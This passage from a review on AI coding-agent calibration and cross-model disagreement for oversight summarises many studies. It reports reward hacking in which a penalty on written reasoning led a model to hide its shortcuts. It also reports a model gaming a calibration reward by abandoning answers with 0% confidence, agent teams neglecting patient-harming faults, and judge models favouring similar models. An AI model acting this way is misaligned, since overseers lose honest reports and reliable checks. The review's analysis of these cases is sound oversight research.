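*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also collected confidence estimates before and during coding work. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families predicted their success on 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench before trying them. All the models were overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer Claude models were less overconfident and ranked tasks better than older ones, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

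Barkan and colleagues tested longer tasks, using 499 from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of changes to real codebases. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after each call they estimated their chance of solving the task. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Its confidence rose faster on tasks it later solved than on those it later failed, so its ranking of tasks by likely success improved early on, but then fell below its starting level. Most of the OpenAI models ranked tasks somewhat better as they worked. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

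Confidence therefore rose during the work for the Sonnet models but fell for Claude Opus 4.5 in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. The tasks, the models and the source of the estimate all differed. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues had another agent look at an unfinished attempt, which may look worse simply because it is unfinished. Whatever the reason, a team can't assume that a mid-task threshold will carry over from one model or set-up to another.

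In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models learn from failure. A model received nine job offers in a row, each for one Python task, and could accept or decline each offer. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average. The model could see the results of its earlier jobs. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate barely changed, and it made roughly nothing.

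Sonnet 3.5's ranking of the tasks did not improve, so it earned more mainly by accepting fewer of them. Every model still predicted success more than half the time, even after failing half its jobs. The decisions to accept or decline were close to rational given those estimates, so the bad decisions came from the estimates. This suggests that showing an agent in a pipeline its own record may help with setting a threshold but won't necessarily help it pick out faulty proposals.

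Small open models do no better at judging short programs. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (October 2026), Rathnasuriya and Yang tested programs written by four code models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Most of their study concerns token probabilities, but they also had a language model estimate, from the problem and the program, whether the program would pass its tests. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.63, about the same as for the much stronger models reviewing whole patches.

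Rathnasuriya and Yang also let the code models decline to answer. The prompt instructed them to answer only when more than 95% confident, and it set a high penalty for mistakes and none for "I don't know." The models tended to write a program anyway. On a task about the difference of two squares, OpenCoder wrote a program that checked for a sum of two squares. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, so it shows only that the instruction is unreliable.

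### Why the estimates are too high

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch acts as an anchor, so an agent that sees coherent code checks whether it looks reasonable and no longer accounts for how hard the task was. The qutebrowser case fits this explanation, and so does the fact that Gemini and Claude seem to have benefited from looking for bugs. But anchoring on a patch can't explain estimates of 64% to 99% made before any patch existed.

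A model might also favour its own work. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini review their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models gave higher estimates to GPT's patches, which may have been better, since GPT solved 35% of the main set of tasks and Gemini 22%. Favouritism is therefore not needed to explain the results, and the estimates were too high whichever model wrote the patch. The test does not cover an agent that defends its own choices within one long session, which is closer to what happened in Barkan and colleagues' experiment.

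Some of the overconfidence may come from task difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six kinds of question. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles but underconfident on easy science questions and reading comprehension. In one set of questions, the models were given a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and had to guess the age at death and state the chance that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within a year, they stated a 34% chance on average, while the true chance was about 10%.

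This pattern appears whenever a model's confidence varies too little with difficulty. A model that gives roughly 75% confidence on every task will look overconfident on tasks it solves 30% of the time and underconfident on tasks it solves 90% of the time. SWE-bench Pro was hard for the models Kaddour and colleagues used. An agent that succeeds on 80% of a company's proposals, as in the running example, could be much less overconfident, so a team shouldn't apply this experiment's 40-point correction to it.

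Tools also seem to affect how sure a model says it is. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, in three set-ups: without tools, with tools it was only told to use, and with tools it had been trained to use. The paper averaged the model's stated confidence in its answers to questions it got wrong in all three set-ups.

| Questions and tool | No tool | Told to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
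|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (NQ), search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Factual questions (HotpotQA), search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024), running code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Maths problems (MATH-500), running code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A crash shows that something is wrong with a program, while a search nearly always returns some text, and the model treats finding something as evidence that its answer is right. Confidence of 87% in wrong answers is still very high, and this was one small model on short questions. If the same holds for code review, being able only to read and search a codebase would raise an agent's confidence. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment were limited in this way, and letting a reviewer run the code might help.

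The last possible cause is training. Reasoning models usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and gets a reward for each correct answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-grounded answer, and that admitting ignorance earns no more than being wrong. This encourages the model to guess rather than state its doubts.

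Rathnasuriya and Yang found a related effect of instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. It raised OpenCoder's average token probability on failing programs from 0.87 to 0.92, with no clear change in how well that probability separated failing programs from passing ones. DeepSeek-Coder's confidence in its failing programs also rose, but its AUROC, a measure of that separation, improved from 0.44 to 0.57. Instruction tuning can therefore raise a model's confidence in bad code whether or not that confidence becomes a better guide to which programs fail.

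### Rewarding calibrated statements

If the reward is the problem, changing it should help. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtract a penalty for the squared gap between that figure and the outcome, known as the Brier score:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out at

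p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 95% earns 0.24. The ordinary reward averages 0.6 in both cases.

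The logarithmic score also favours honest probabilities, but adding it to the reward for correctness can make a deliberately wrong answer more rewarding than an honest attempt. A model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a model that deliberately answers wrongly with 0% confidence would receive 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty has an upper limit.

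They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from several passages. Before training, they removed some of the relevant passages so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
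| None | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a second model trained to judge answers | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the model seems to have stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer. That would explain its ECE of 0.37 at 63% accuracy and its AUROC of 0.50. The new reward barely reduced accuracy and improved both calibration and ranking. On maths problems, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

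The ranking carried over almost fully to the other sets, but much of the calibration did not. An ECE of 0.21 means stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average, so a fixed threshold would need new outcome data for each new kind of task, while a review quota might not. All these tests used short-answer questions, and none involved code changes.

Xuan and colleagues found that the method can go wrong with agents that use search. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B with the same reward, its accuracy on one set of factual questions fell from 43% to 22%. Its AUROC rose to 0.94 and its ECE dropped to 0.09, so someone who checked only the confidence signal would have thought the training had worked very well. They conclude that the model was exploiting the reward, because a wrong answer with 0% confidence receives no penalty. The incentive to try can also be weak. On a question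 with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.04, and giving up earns 0.

Their remedy gives every correct answer a reward of at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0, and adjusts for confidence within those limits. With this change, accuracy rose slightly, to 46%, and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.30. The improvement in calibration carried over from a stored copy of Wikipedia to live web search. There, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.82 for the 3-billion-parameter model but fell from 0.83 to 0.77 for Qwen3-4B. A coding agent trained with the plain reward might similarly learn to submit a perfunctory patch marked 0% confident whenever a task looked hard. The pipeline would flag every such patch, but engineers would have to do the work themselves.

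### Training against the outcome of a whole task

A coding agent takes dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded, so individual steps may have no right answer to score against. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) instead scores the agent's confidence at every step against the final result. The agent attempts each task six times and states at every step how likely the attempt is to succeed. When an attempt ends, all its steps receive the same label, success or failure, and the Brier score rewards or penalizes the confidence stated at each step.

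Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B in three text-based environments: household chores (ALFWorld), adventure games (TextWorld) and a simulated shop (WebShop). On recorded attempts, the AUROC of the agent's confidence rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Much of that performance doesn't require insight from the agent, because long attempts usually fail, and step number and output length alone gave AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.86. After Hathidara adjusted for both, the trained agent's confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained agent's was close to chance.

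In live ALFWorld runs, training reduced ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Only 6% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent could get a low ECE by always stating 6%, and average confidence did fall from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The first three steps provide better evidence, since AUROC there rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% led to success, up from 49% before training. The agent completed as many tasks as before.

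After training, the agent was better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but not at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Its AUROC for comparing attempts at one task was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 after, with no significant gain. The improvement in predicting task failure was already present at the first step, before the agent had received any feedback. In a pipeline, such a signal could help decide which tickets to give to an agent and which to an engineer, but it would help much less in judging whether a particular patch works.

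The result was more hopeful in TextWorld, where the trained agent got better at comparing attempts in the first few steps, though the gain disappeared over the whole episode. Hathidara calls this a transfer to a second environment, but the agent trained again in TextWorld, so the result shows that the method works there, not that the learned confidence carries over. A company would probably have to repeat the training on its own tasks.

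### When training changes the words and not the work

Training on what a model says can also hide the evidence that reviewers need. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a result on this from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The result concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut, such as satisfying a check without doing the task. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty reached the model's written reasoning.

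During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

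This was one small run, and it concerned written reasoning, not stated probabilities. A calibration reward is also safer than a penalty on words, because hiding a doubt lowers the model's reward whenever its answer is wrong. That protection depends on the outcome label being right. If a patch passes the tests by using a shortcut, it is labeled "success", and the training teaches the model to state high confidence in the shortcut.

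A team could unintentionally create the same pressure by training an agent on its review history and counting every automatically accepted proposal as a success. The agent would then get more reward for stating 95% confidence than 60%, and for leaving out of its notes that it never checked the mobile version of the login page.

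## Experiments that use disagreement between models as an alarm

A model that misreads a task can make the same mistake in every sample and still report high confidence. A second model may read the task differently, and a pipeline can treat their disagreement as an alarm. How the pipeline measures disagreement depends on what the models produce.

In the simplest comparison, several models read the same proposal and each votes to approve or reject it. The pipeline can count the rejections or compute the entropy of the vote from each verdict's share. With five reviewers, a 4–1 split has an entropy of 0.50 and a 3–2 split 0.67. Entropy is zero whether all five approve or all five reject, so the pipeline also has to check which verdict won.

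For code, two models can each write a patch, and the pipeline can run both patches on the same inputs:

patch disagreement = inputs on which the outputs differ ÷ all inputs

This is differential testing. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) explains that if two programs meant to satisfy the same specification give different outputs on the same input, at least one has a bug. In the earlier login example, the "<" and "<=" versions differ on one of the four inputs, so their disagreement is 25%.

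When two programs have behaved the same on every test so far, *BACE* (2026) describes a way to search for inputs that reveal a difference. A language model reads both programs and the tests they pass, then writes a script that generates inputs on which they might differ. The system runs both programs on these inputs and keeps any that produce different results. In the login example, an engineer would then have a specific question to settle, which is whether someone with three failed attempts may try again.

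*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that disagreement can come from a vague issue description, an invalid generated input or an unreliable test environment, as well as from the patches themselves. A vague description is a good reason to escalate because somebody has to decide what the request means, but escalating the disagreements caused by invalid inputs or unreliable test environments only wastes a reviewer's time.

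### Why plans are harder to compare

A pipeline can't run two plans on the same inputs, but it can compare their steps and their intended end states. A simple measure for the steps is

step distance = 1 − (steps in both plans ÷ distinct steps in either plan)

Suppose the task is to rename the database column that counts failed logins, and three models propose plans:

- Plan A adds a column with the new name, writes every change to both columns, copies the old data, switches the code to the new column and deletes the old one.
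- Plan B takes the login service offline, renames the column, switches the code to the new name and brings the service back.
- Plan C has the same five steps as plan A but deletes the old column before switching the code.

| Plans compared | Steps in common | Step distance | Intended end state | Faulty plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 of 8 | 0.88 | Same | Neither, if a short outage is acceptable |
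| A and C | 5 of 5 | 0 | Same | C, because the code still needs the deleted column |

An alarm based on step distance would flag the two good plans and pass the faulty one, plan C. Comparing end states removes the false alarm but still misses the fault, because plan C goes wrong partway through. The pipeline would have to compare the state of the system after each step to catch it.

Semantic distance is 1 minus the similarity of the two plans' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Computing it doesn't require matching steps one by one. Plans A and C would probably still have a small distance between them, since their wording is almost the same.

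Two very different plans can both be good, so disagreement between plans is weaker evidence of a fault than disagreement between programs whose specification allows only one output. If two such programs give different outputs, at least one of them is wrong.

### One model's probabilities for another model's text

A second model can also supply a signal without writing anything. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give it the task and the first model's answer, and record the probability q that it assigns to each of the answer's n tokens. Cross-model perplexity is

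cross-model perplexity = e^(−(log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log qₙ) ÷ n)

It equals 1 if the second model gave every token a probability of 100%, and it rises as the probabilities fall. Cross-model entropy uses the second model's probabilities for all the tokens that could have come at each position:

cross-model entropy = average over positions of (− sum over candidates of q × log q)

The measures respond to different things. Suppose that in the earlier example of the 40-token login patch with the faulty "<=", the second model also gives each of the other 39 tokens a probability of 99%.

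| Second model's probabilities at the comparison | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "<=" 99%, one other token 1% | 1.010 | 0.056 |
| "<=" 44%, "<" 55%, one other token 1% | 1.031 | 0.073 |
| "<=" 5%, "<" 94%, one other token 1% | 1.088 | 0.061 |

Perplexity is highest when the second model strongly favours a different token, while entropy is highest when that model is undecided. Both are averages, so in a long patch a single bad token would have little effect on either, as with averages of a model's own probabilities.

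The pipeline needs the second model's probabilities but only the first model's text, so a team could use an open model to check patches from a closed one.

Gorbett and Jana tested the measures on short questions and school maths problems, using seven open models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average AUROC for the first model's own entropy and for whichever cross-model measure did better.

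| Benchmark | Own entropy | Better cross-model measure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 0.595 | 0.727 (perplexity) |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0.584 | 0.623 (perplexity) |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) with a passage to read | 0.732 | 0.743 (entropy) |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 0.779 | 0.750 (perplexity) |

On MMLU, cross-model perplexity beat the model's own entropy for 12 of 15 pairs of models. If the gain were as large for code as on MMLU, and the bell-curve assumption used for other signals held, the 300 reviews in the running example would include about 111 of the 200 faults instead of 80. But the gain on GSM8K was much smaller, and on trivia questions without a passage, the model's own entropy did better on average.

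Results also vary widely between pairs of models, which the averages don't show. When Qwen2.5-7B read OLMo-7B's answers to MMLU questions, its perplexity had an AUROC of 0.90, while OLMo's own entropy was no better than guessing. When Qwen read Mistral-7B's trivia answers, its perplexity scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85. Qwen and Mistral were almost equally accurate on the trivia benchmark, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that the signal fails when both models have the same knowledge gaps. A team would have to test its own pair of models before relying on the signal.

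A stronger second model helped on trivia but made no clear difference on MMLU, where pairs of similarly sized models from different companies did as well as pairs with a large gap in accuracy. The second model was at least as accurate as the first in every pair, so the tests don't show whether a weak model can check a strong one.

On maths, checking whether the second model's own answer matched the first's worked far better than using perplexity. Among pairs with an accuracy gap above five points, it reached an AUROC of 0.90 on GSM8K, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. It takes more computation, and some of the advantage comes from using a more accurate model, whose answers are close to an answer key. Still, the result supports comparing two independent patches over computing one model's probabilities for the other's patch.

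None of these tests involved code, which Gorbett and Jana leave to future work. They also warn that perplexity can penalize wording. A good variable name that the second model would not have chosen would count against a patch, just as a wrong operator would.

### Adding disagreement to self-consistency

Self-consistency and cross-model disagreement can work together. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, published in April, combine them using semantic similarity:

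own uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among one model's answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between that model's answers and those of the whole group of models

cross-model term = total uncertainty − own uncertainty

Suppose a model's plans for renaming the column have an average similarity of 0.95 to one another but only 0.60 to the group's plans. Its own uncertainty is 0.05, which looks safe, but the cross-model term adds 0.35, for a total of 0.40.

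The main experiments used five models from 2024, each from a different company and with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The ten tasks included question answering, translation, summarisation and maths. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested whether the cross-model term catches confident errors. They pooled all the tasks and took the 5% of items on which a model's own answers varied least, all of which a team using self-consistency alone would accept. Among these items, the cross-model term was significantly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. Across the full pool, it separated wrong from correct answers less well as the models' own uncertainty rose.

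To save money, a team might call a second model only when the first model's samples disagree. Some earlier methods do this, and Hamidieh and colleagues argue that it misses the errors for which a second model is most useful. However, the pool mixes very different tasks, so part of the gap in the 5% test may reflect differences between tasks. A team also can't tell from a difference in scores how many extra reviews it would need to catch those errors.

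The total measure had a higher average AUROC than self-consistency on all ten tasks, with the same number of samples. The largest gain was 0.15, on HotpotQA. In a separate test on short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The practical gains were smaller. If a system accepted the 80% of HotpotQA answers with the lowest uncertainty, 69.2% of them would be correct under the total measure and 66.2% under self-consistency. On maths problems, with the same 80% cutoff, accuracy was slightly lower under the total measure (54.2%) than under self-consistency (54.8%).

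The results also support the concern about plans. The cross-model term worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same items right, such as translation, and worst on tasks where they got different items right. Summaries were the extreme case, because a text has many good summaries, so the models' answers differed even when they were right. A task can also have many good plans, though Hamidieh and colleagues did not test plans.

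### Three models that agreed and were usually wrong

Kaddour and colleagues measured agreement on the coding tasks where GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had been overconfident. They turned each estimate into a forecast of success or failure, with 50% as the dividing line. Before the work began, all three models made the same forecast on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct. With the adversarial prompt, which told the models to look for bugs, all three made the same forecast on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those were correct.

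On the study's 100 tasks, that is about 76 unanimous wrong forecasts before the work and about 27 with the adversarial prompt. Much of the early agreement could occur without any insight into the tasks, and agreement provides little information when every model nearly always gives the same verdict. If three models each predicted success 95% of the time at random, they would agree on 86% of tasks. Gemini's average estimate was 99%, so it almost never predicted failure.

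The 13% figure is lower than any of the three models' success rates, probably because each model was predicting whether its own attempt would succeed, and an agreement counted as correct only if it matched the outcomes of all three attempts. The figure therefore shouldn't be read as the chance that a unanimously approved patch works.

The adversarial reviewers had a different prompt, but they also saw the finished patches, while the first forecasts came before any patch existed. The adversarial estimates averaged 47% to 62%, close to the 50% dividing line, so small differences between models were enough to split the forecast. Some of the new disagreement may therefore reflect the choice of 50% more than any fault the models found. Escalating every split forecast would have sent 56 of the 100 tasks to a person, up from 13.

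### Collecting verdicts before the models see one another's

A reviewer that knows others are checking the same change may check less, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect by comparing single agents with teams of nine. Each team had one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model, and each coder built one part of a program.

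In one task, the agents' program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The two goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose between them. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models.

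To explain the gap, another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the complete program, whether any noticed that it would harm patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for testing and noticing reduced the difference to 17 points, and adjusting for attempts to fix reduced it to 4. So teams noticed problems less often and also left problems alone after noticing them, often because the fault lay outside an agent's assigned part.

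Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Adding a group chat or telling every coder that it was personally responsible did not reliably close it either. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification plus one coder who was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. In a second task, building a news recommender, the gaps were smaller, and it was less clear that diffusion of responsibility explained them.

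Srinivasan and colleagues did not test panels that vote on proposals, so any lesson for such panels is an inference. If a reviewing model can see that two others have approved a patch, it may skip its own tests, so three approvals may rest on one check. Hiding the other verdicts and asking each model to judge the whole change can reduce this risk. Hiding verdicts may not be enough if each model can still detect that it is one of several reviewers.

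More direct evidence comes from experiments on debate, in which models read one another's answers and may revise their own. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small open model debate each question. In a comparison condition, the copies reconsidered their answers the same number of times without seeing one another's. The share of questions on which all three gave the same wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher with debate, depending on the model.

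Debate also removed the alarm. Among questions on which the copies disagreed at first, 94% to 99% of groups were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% of groups that had reconsidered separately. Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as an effective number of voters:

effective voters = 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the copies' errors. Three copies count as three voters if their errors are unrelated, and as one if they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds of debate, they counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they had no contact with each other.

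In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) held debates between Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B. Before debating, the models gave differing answers to 1,963 of 4,158 difficult multiple-choice questions. After three rounds, they agreed on a wrong answer to 586 questions, including 469 on which they had initially disagreed. An alarm triggered by disagreement in the first answers would therefore have flagged 80% of these unanimous errors. An alarm triggered by disagreement after the debate would have missed them all, because the models agreed by then.

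The early alarm would also have sent 47% of all questions to a person. At least 1,356 of the disputed questions ended in a unanimous correct answer, so most of the flags would have been unnecessary. Wang and colleagues also tested a rule that averaged the models' stated probabilities after the debate and flagged any leading answer below 95%. It caught 79% of the unanimous errors and flagged 27% of the unanimous correct answers, compared with at least 39% of those correct answers for the early alarm. Even when models settle on one answer, their stated probabilities may still show some doubt, and a pipeline loses that information if it records only the final vote.

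A pipeline can therefore save the first verdicts before allowing any discussion. It can also save the original tests before a model revises them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that a test written before a patch exists provides different evidence from one that a model revised after seeing the patch's output.

### Any dissent or a lost majority

The pipeline can escalate a proposal if even one model rejects it, or only if most of them do. Suppose three models each independently reject half of the faulty proposals and 10% of the correct ones. In the running example, with 200 faulty and 800 correct proposals, escalating on a single rejection would catch 175 faults and raise 217 false alarms. Escalating on a majority would catch 100 faults and raise 22 false alarms.

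Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, argue for accepting a database query only when every model on a panel approves it. They reason that accepting a wrong query, which can silently corrupt later work, is worse than sending a good one to a person, and that a majority vote can amplify an error several models share. They tested panels of up to six open models, checking each query's results on ten databases. Small unanimous panels of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries while still passing many good ones, but the outcome depended heavily on which models were on the panel.

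In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had a larger panel of 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs, then compared the verdicts with human labels. The judges, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, approved nearly all the valid feedback, but most caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The table applies the judges' error rates to the running example.

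| Escalate when | Faulty items caught | Correct items flagged | Faults caught, of 200 | Total reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority rejects | 19% | probably under 5% | 38 | probably under 80 |
| At least 4 of 14 reject | 31% | 4.5% | 62 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone rejects | 54% | 16% | 107 | 237 |
| Any of the 14 rejects | 71–74% | up to 42% | 142–148 | up to about 480 |

The figures for any dissent come from counts of how many judges labelled each item correctly. The 42% is an upper limit because the counts include missing votes as wrong votes. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off of four votes using the same human labels, so it might work less well on new items.

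Majority voting did badly because most judges approved most faulty items. Adding similar judges doesn't make a majority against a fault more likely. The any-dissent rule, which flags an item if even one judge rejects it, catches far more faults, but fewer than it would with independent judges. If 14 judges each caught 20% of faults independently, the rule would catch 96%. The real panel missed 26% to 29% because the judges tended to overlook the same items.

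Sending a proposal to review after any dissent, instead of after four rejections, would add about 380 reviews in the running example and catch about 83 more faults. That is worthwhile if an escaped error costs more than about 4.6 times as much as a review, and the example assumes it costs ten times as much. In the table, Gemini alone caught more faults than the four-vote rule did with all 14 judges, which suggests that choosing a strict judge can matter more than adding judges. However, the judges were assessing comments about student programs, and the results could be different for patches to a large codebase.

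A split vote may also mean that the majority is unreliable. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), five models judged records of agents at work. When all five agreed, they matched the reference label on 84 of 86 items. On the 140 items where they reached only a majority, the individual judges' accuracy ranged from 44% to 61%. Escalating every disagreement would have sent about 65% of the items, including ties, to a person.

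If reviewers can read only 300 proposals a week, the any-dissent rule may flag too many. The pipeline can then send the proposals with the most rejections first. A proposal that only one model rejects would still rank above one that every model approves, and a person would review it whenever reviewers had time left.

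## Measurements of how often different models make the same mistake

A disagreement alarm stays silent when two models give the same wrong answer. The share of the first model's errors that it misses is the product of two rates:

share missed = chance that the second model is wrong on those items too × chance that the two wrong answers match

Suppose two models each get 20% of items wrong, and when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the second model is wrong on 20% of the items the first gets wrong, so the disagreement trigger misses 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of the first model's errors. If the second model is wrong on 60% of those items, the trigger misses 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

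The table applies both cases to the running example of 1,000 proposals, 200 of them faulty, with half an hour per review and five hours per escaped error. It assumes each task has only one correct result, so two correct proposals never disagree.

| | Independent errors | Second model wrong on 60% of the first's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Faults flagged | 176 | 128 |
| Faults missed | 24 | 72 |
| Correct proposals flagged | 160 | 80 |
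| Reviews | 336 | 208 |
| Cost in hours | 288 | 464 |

Shared errors triple the number of missed faults. They also halve the false alarms, because when more of the second model's mistakes overlap with the first model's, fewer fall on cases the first model got right. The total time still rises by 176 hours, but stays below the 500 hours needed to review everything.

Many studies report ρ, the correlation between two models' errors. For two models with the same error rate e,

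chance that the second model is also wrong = e + ρ × (1 − e)

The second case above has a correlation of 0.5, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. This correlation covers only the first of the two rates, so it doesn't show whether the wrong answers match.

### Matching wrong answers

The 60% in the example comes from measurements in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which studied more than 350 models, most of them through two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

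Some pairs of models nearly always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two Llama models did so 97% of the time, which is unsurprising because Meta built one on the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A team that chooses a second model only because another company sells it could end up with a near copy of the first.

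More accurate models also made matching errors more often. On Helm, the match rate was about 2 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company, and about 13.5 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company nearly 7 and a shared architecture nearly 8. Some matches may occur because a wrong option is close to correct and any good model is likely to choose it, but checking for disagreement between models still misses those errors.

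The match rate ignores how often both models are wrong in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that combines the two, called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models put average probabilities a and b on the correct option, and each question has k options, it is

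chance agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) ÷ (k − 1)

For two models that are right 80% of the time on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.013, or about 65%. The following figures assume each model puts all its probability on one option. In the 36% case above, both models are right on 72% of items and give the same wrong answer on 7.2%, so they agree on 79.2% and the similarity is 0.40. In the 12% case, the similarity is 0.03.

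Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On two sets of hard questions, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty did not seem to be the main reason, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, but its cause is still unknown.

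Similarity between models also matters when the second model reviews the first one's answers instead of producing its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers without an answer key. Each model gave higher marks to models similar to it, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of answers from Llama 3.1 70B. Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, getting 51% right against Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

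### Newer models from different companies

Those two studies mostly cover models from 2024 or earlier. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three newer Claude models on 46 GPQA science questions, as an exploratory addition to the study of repeated samples.

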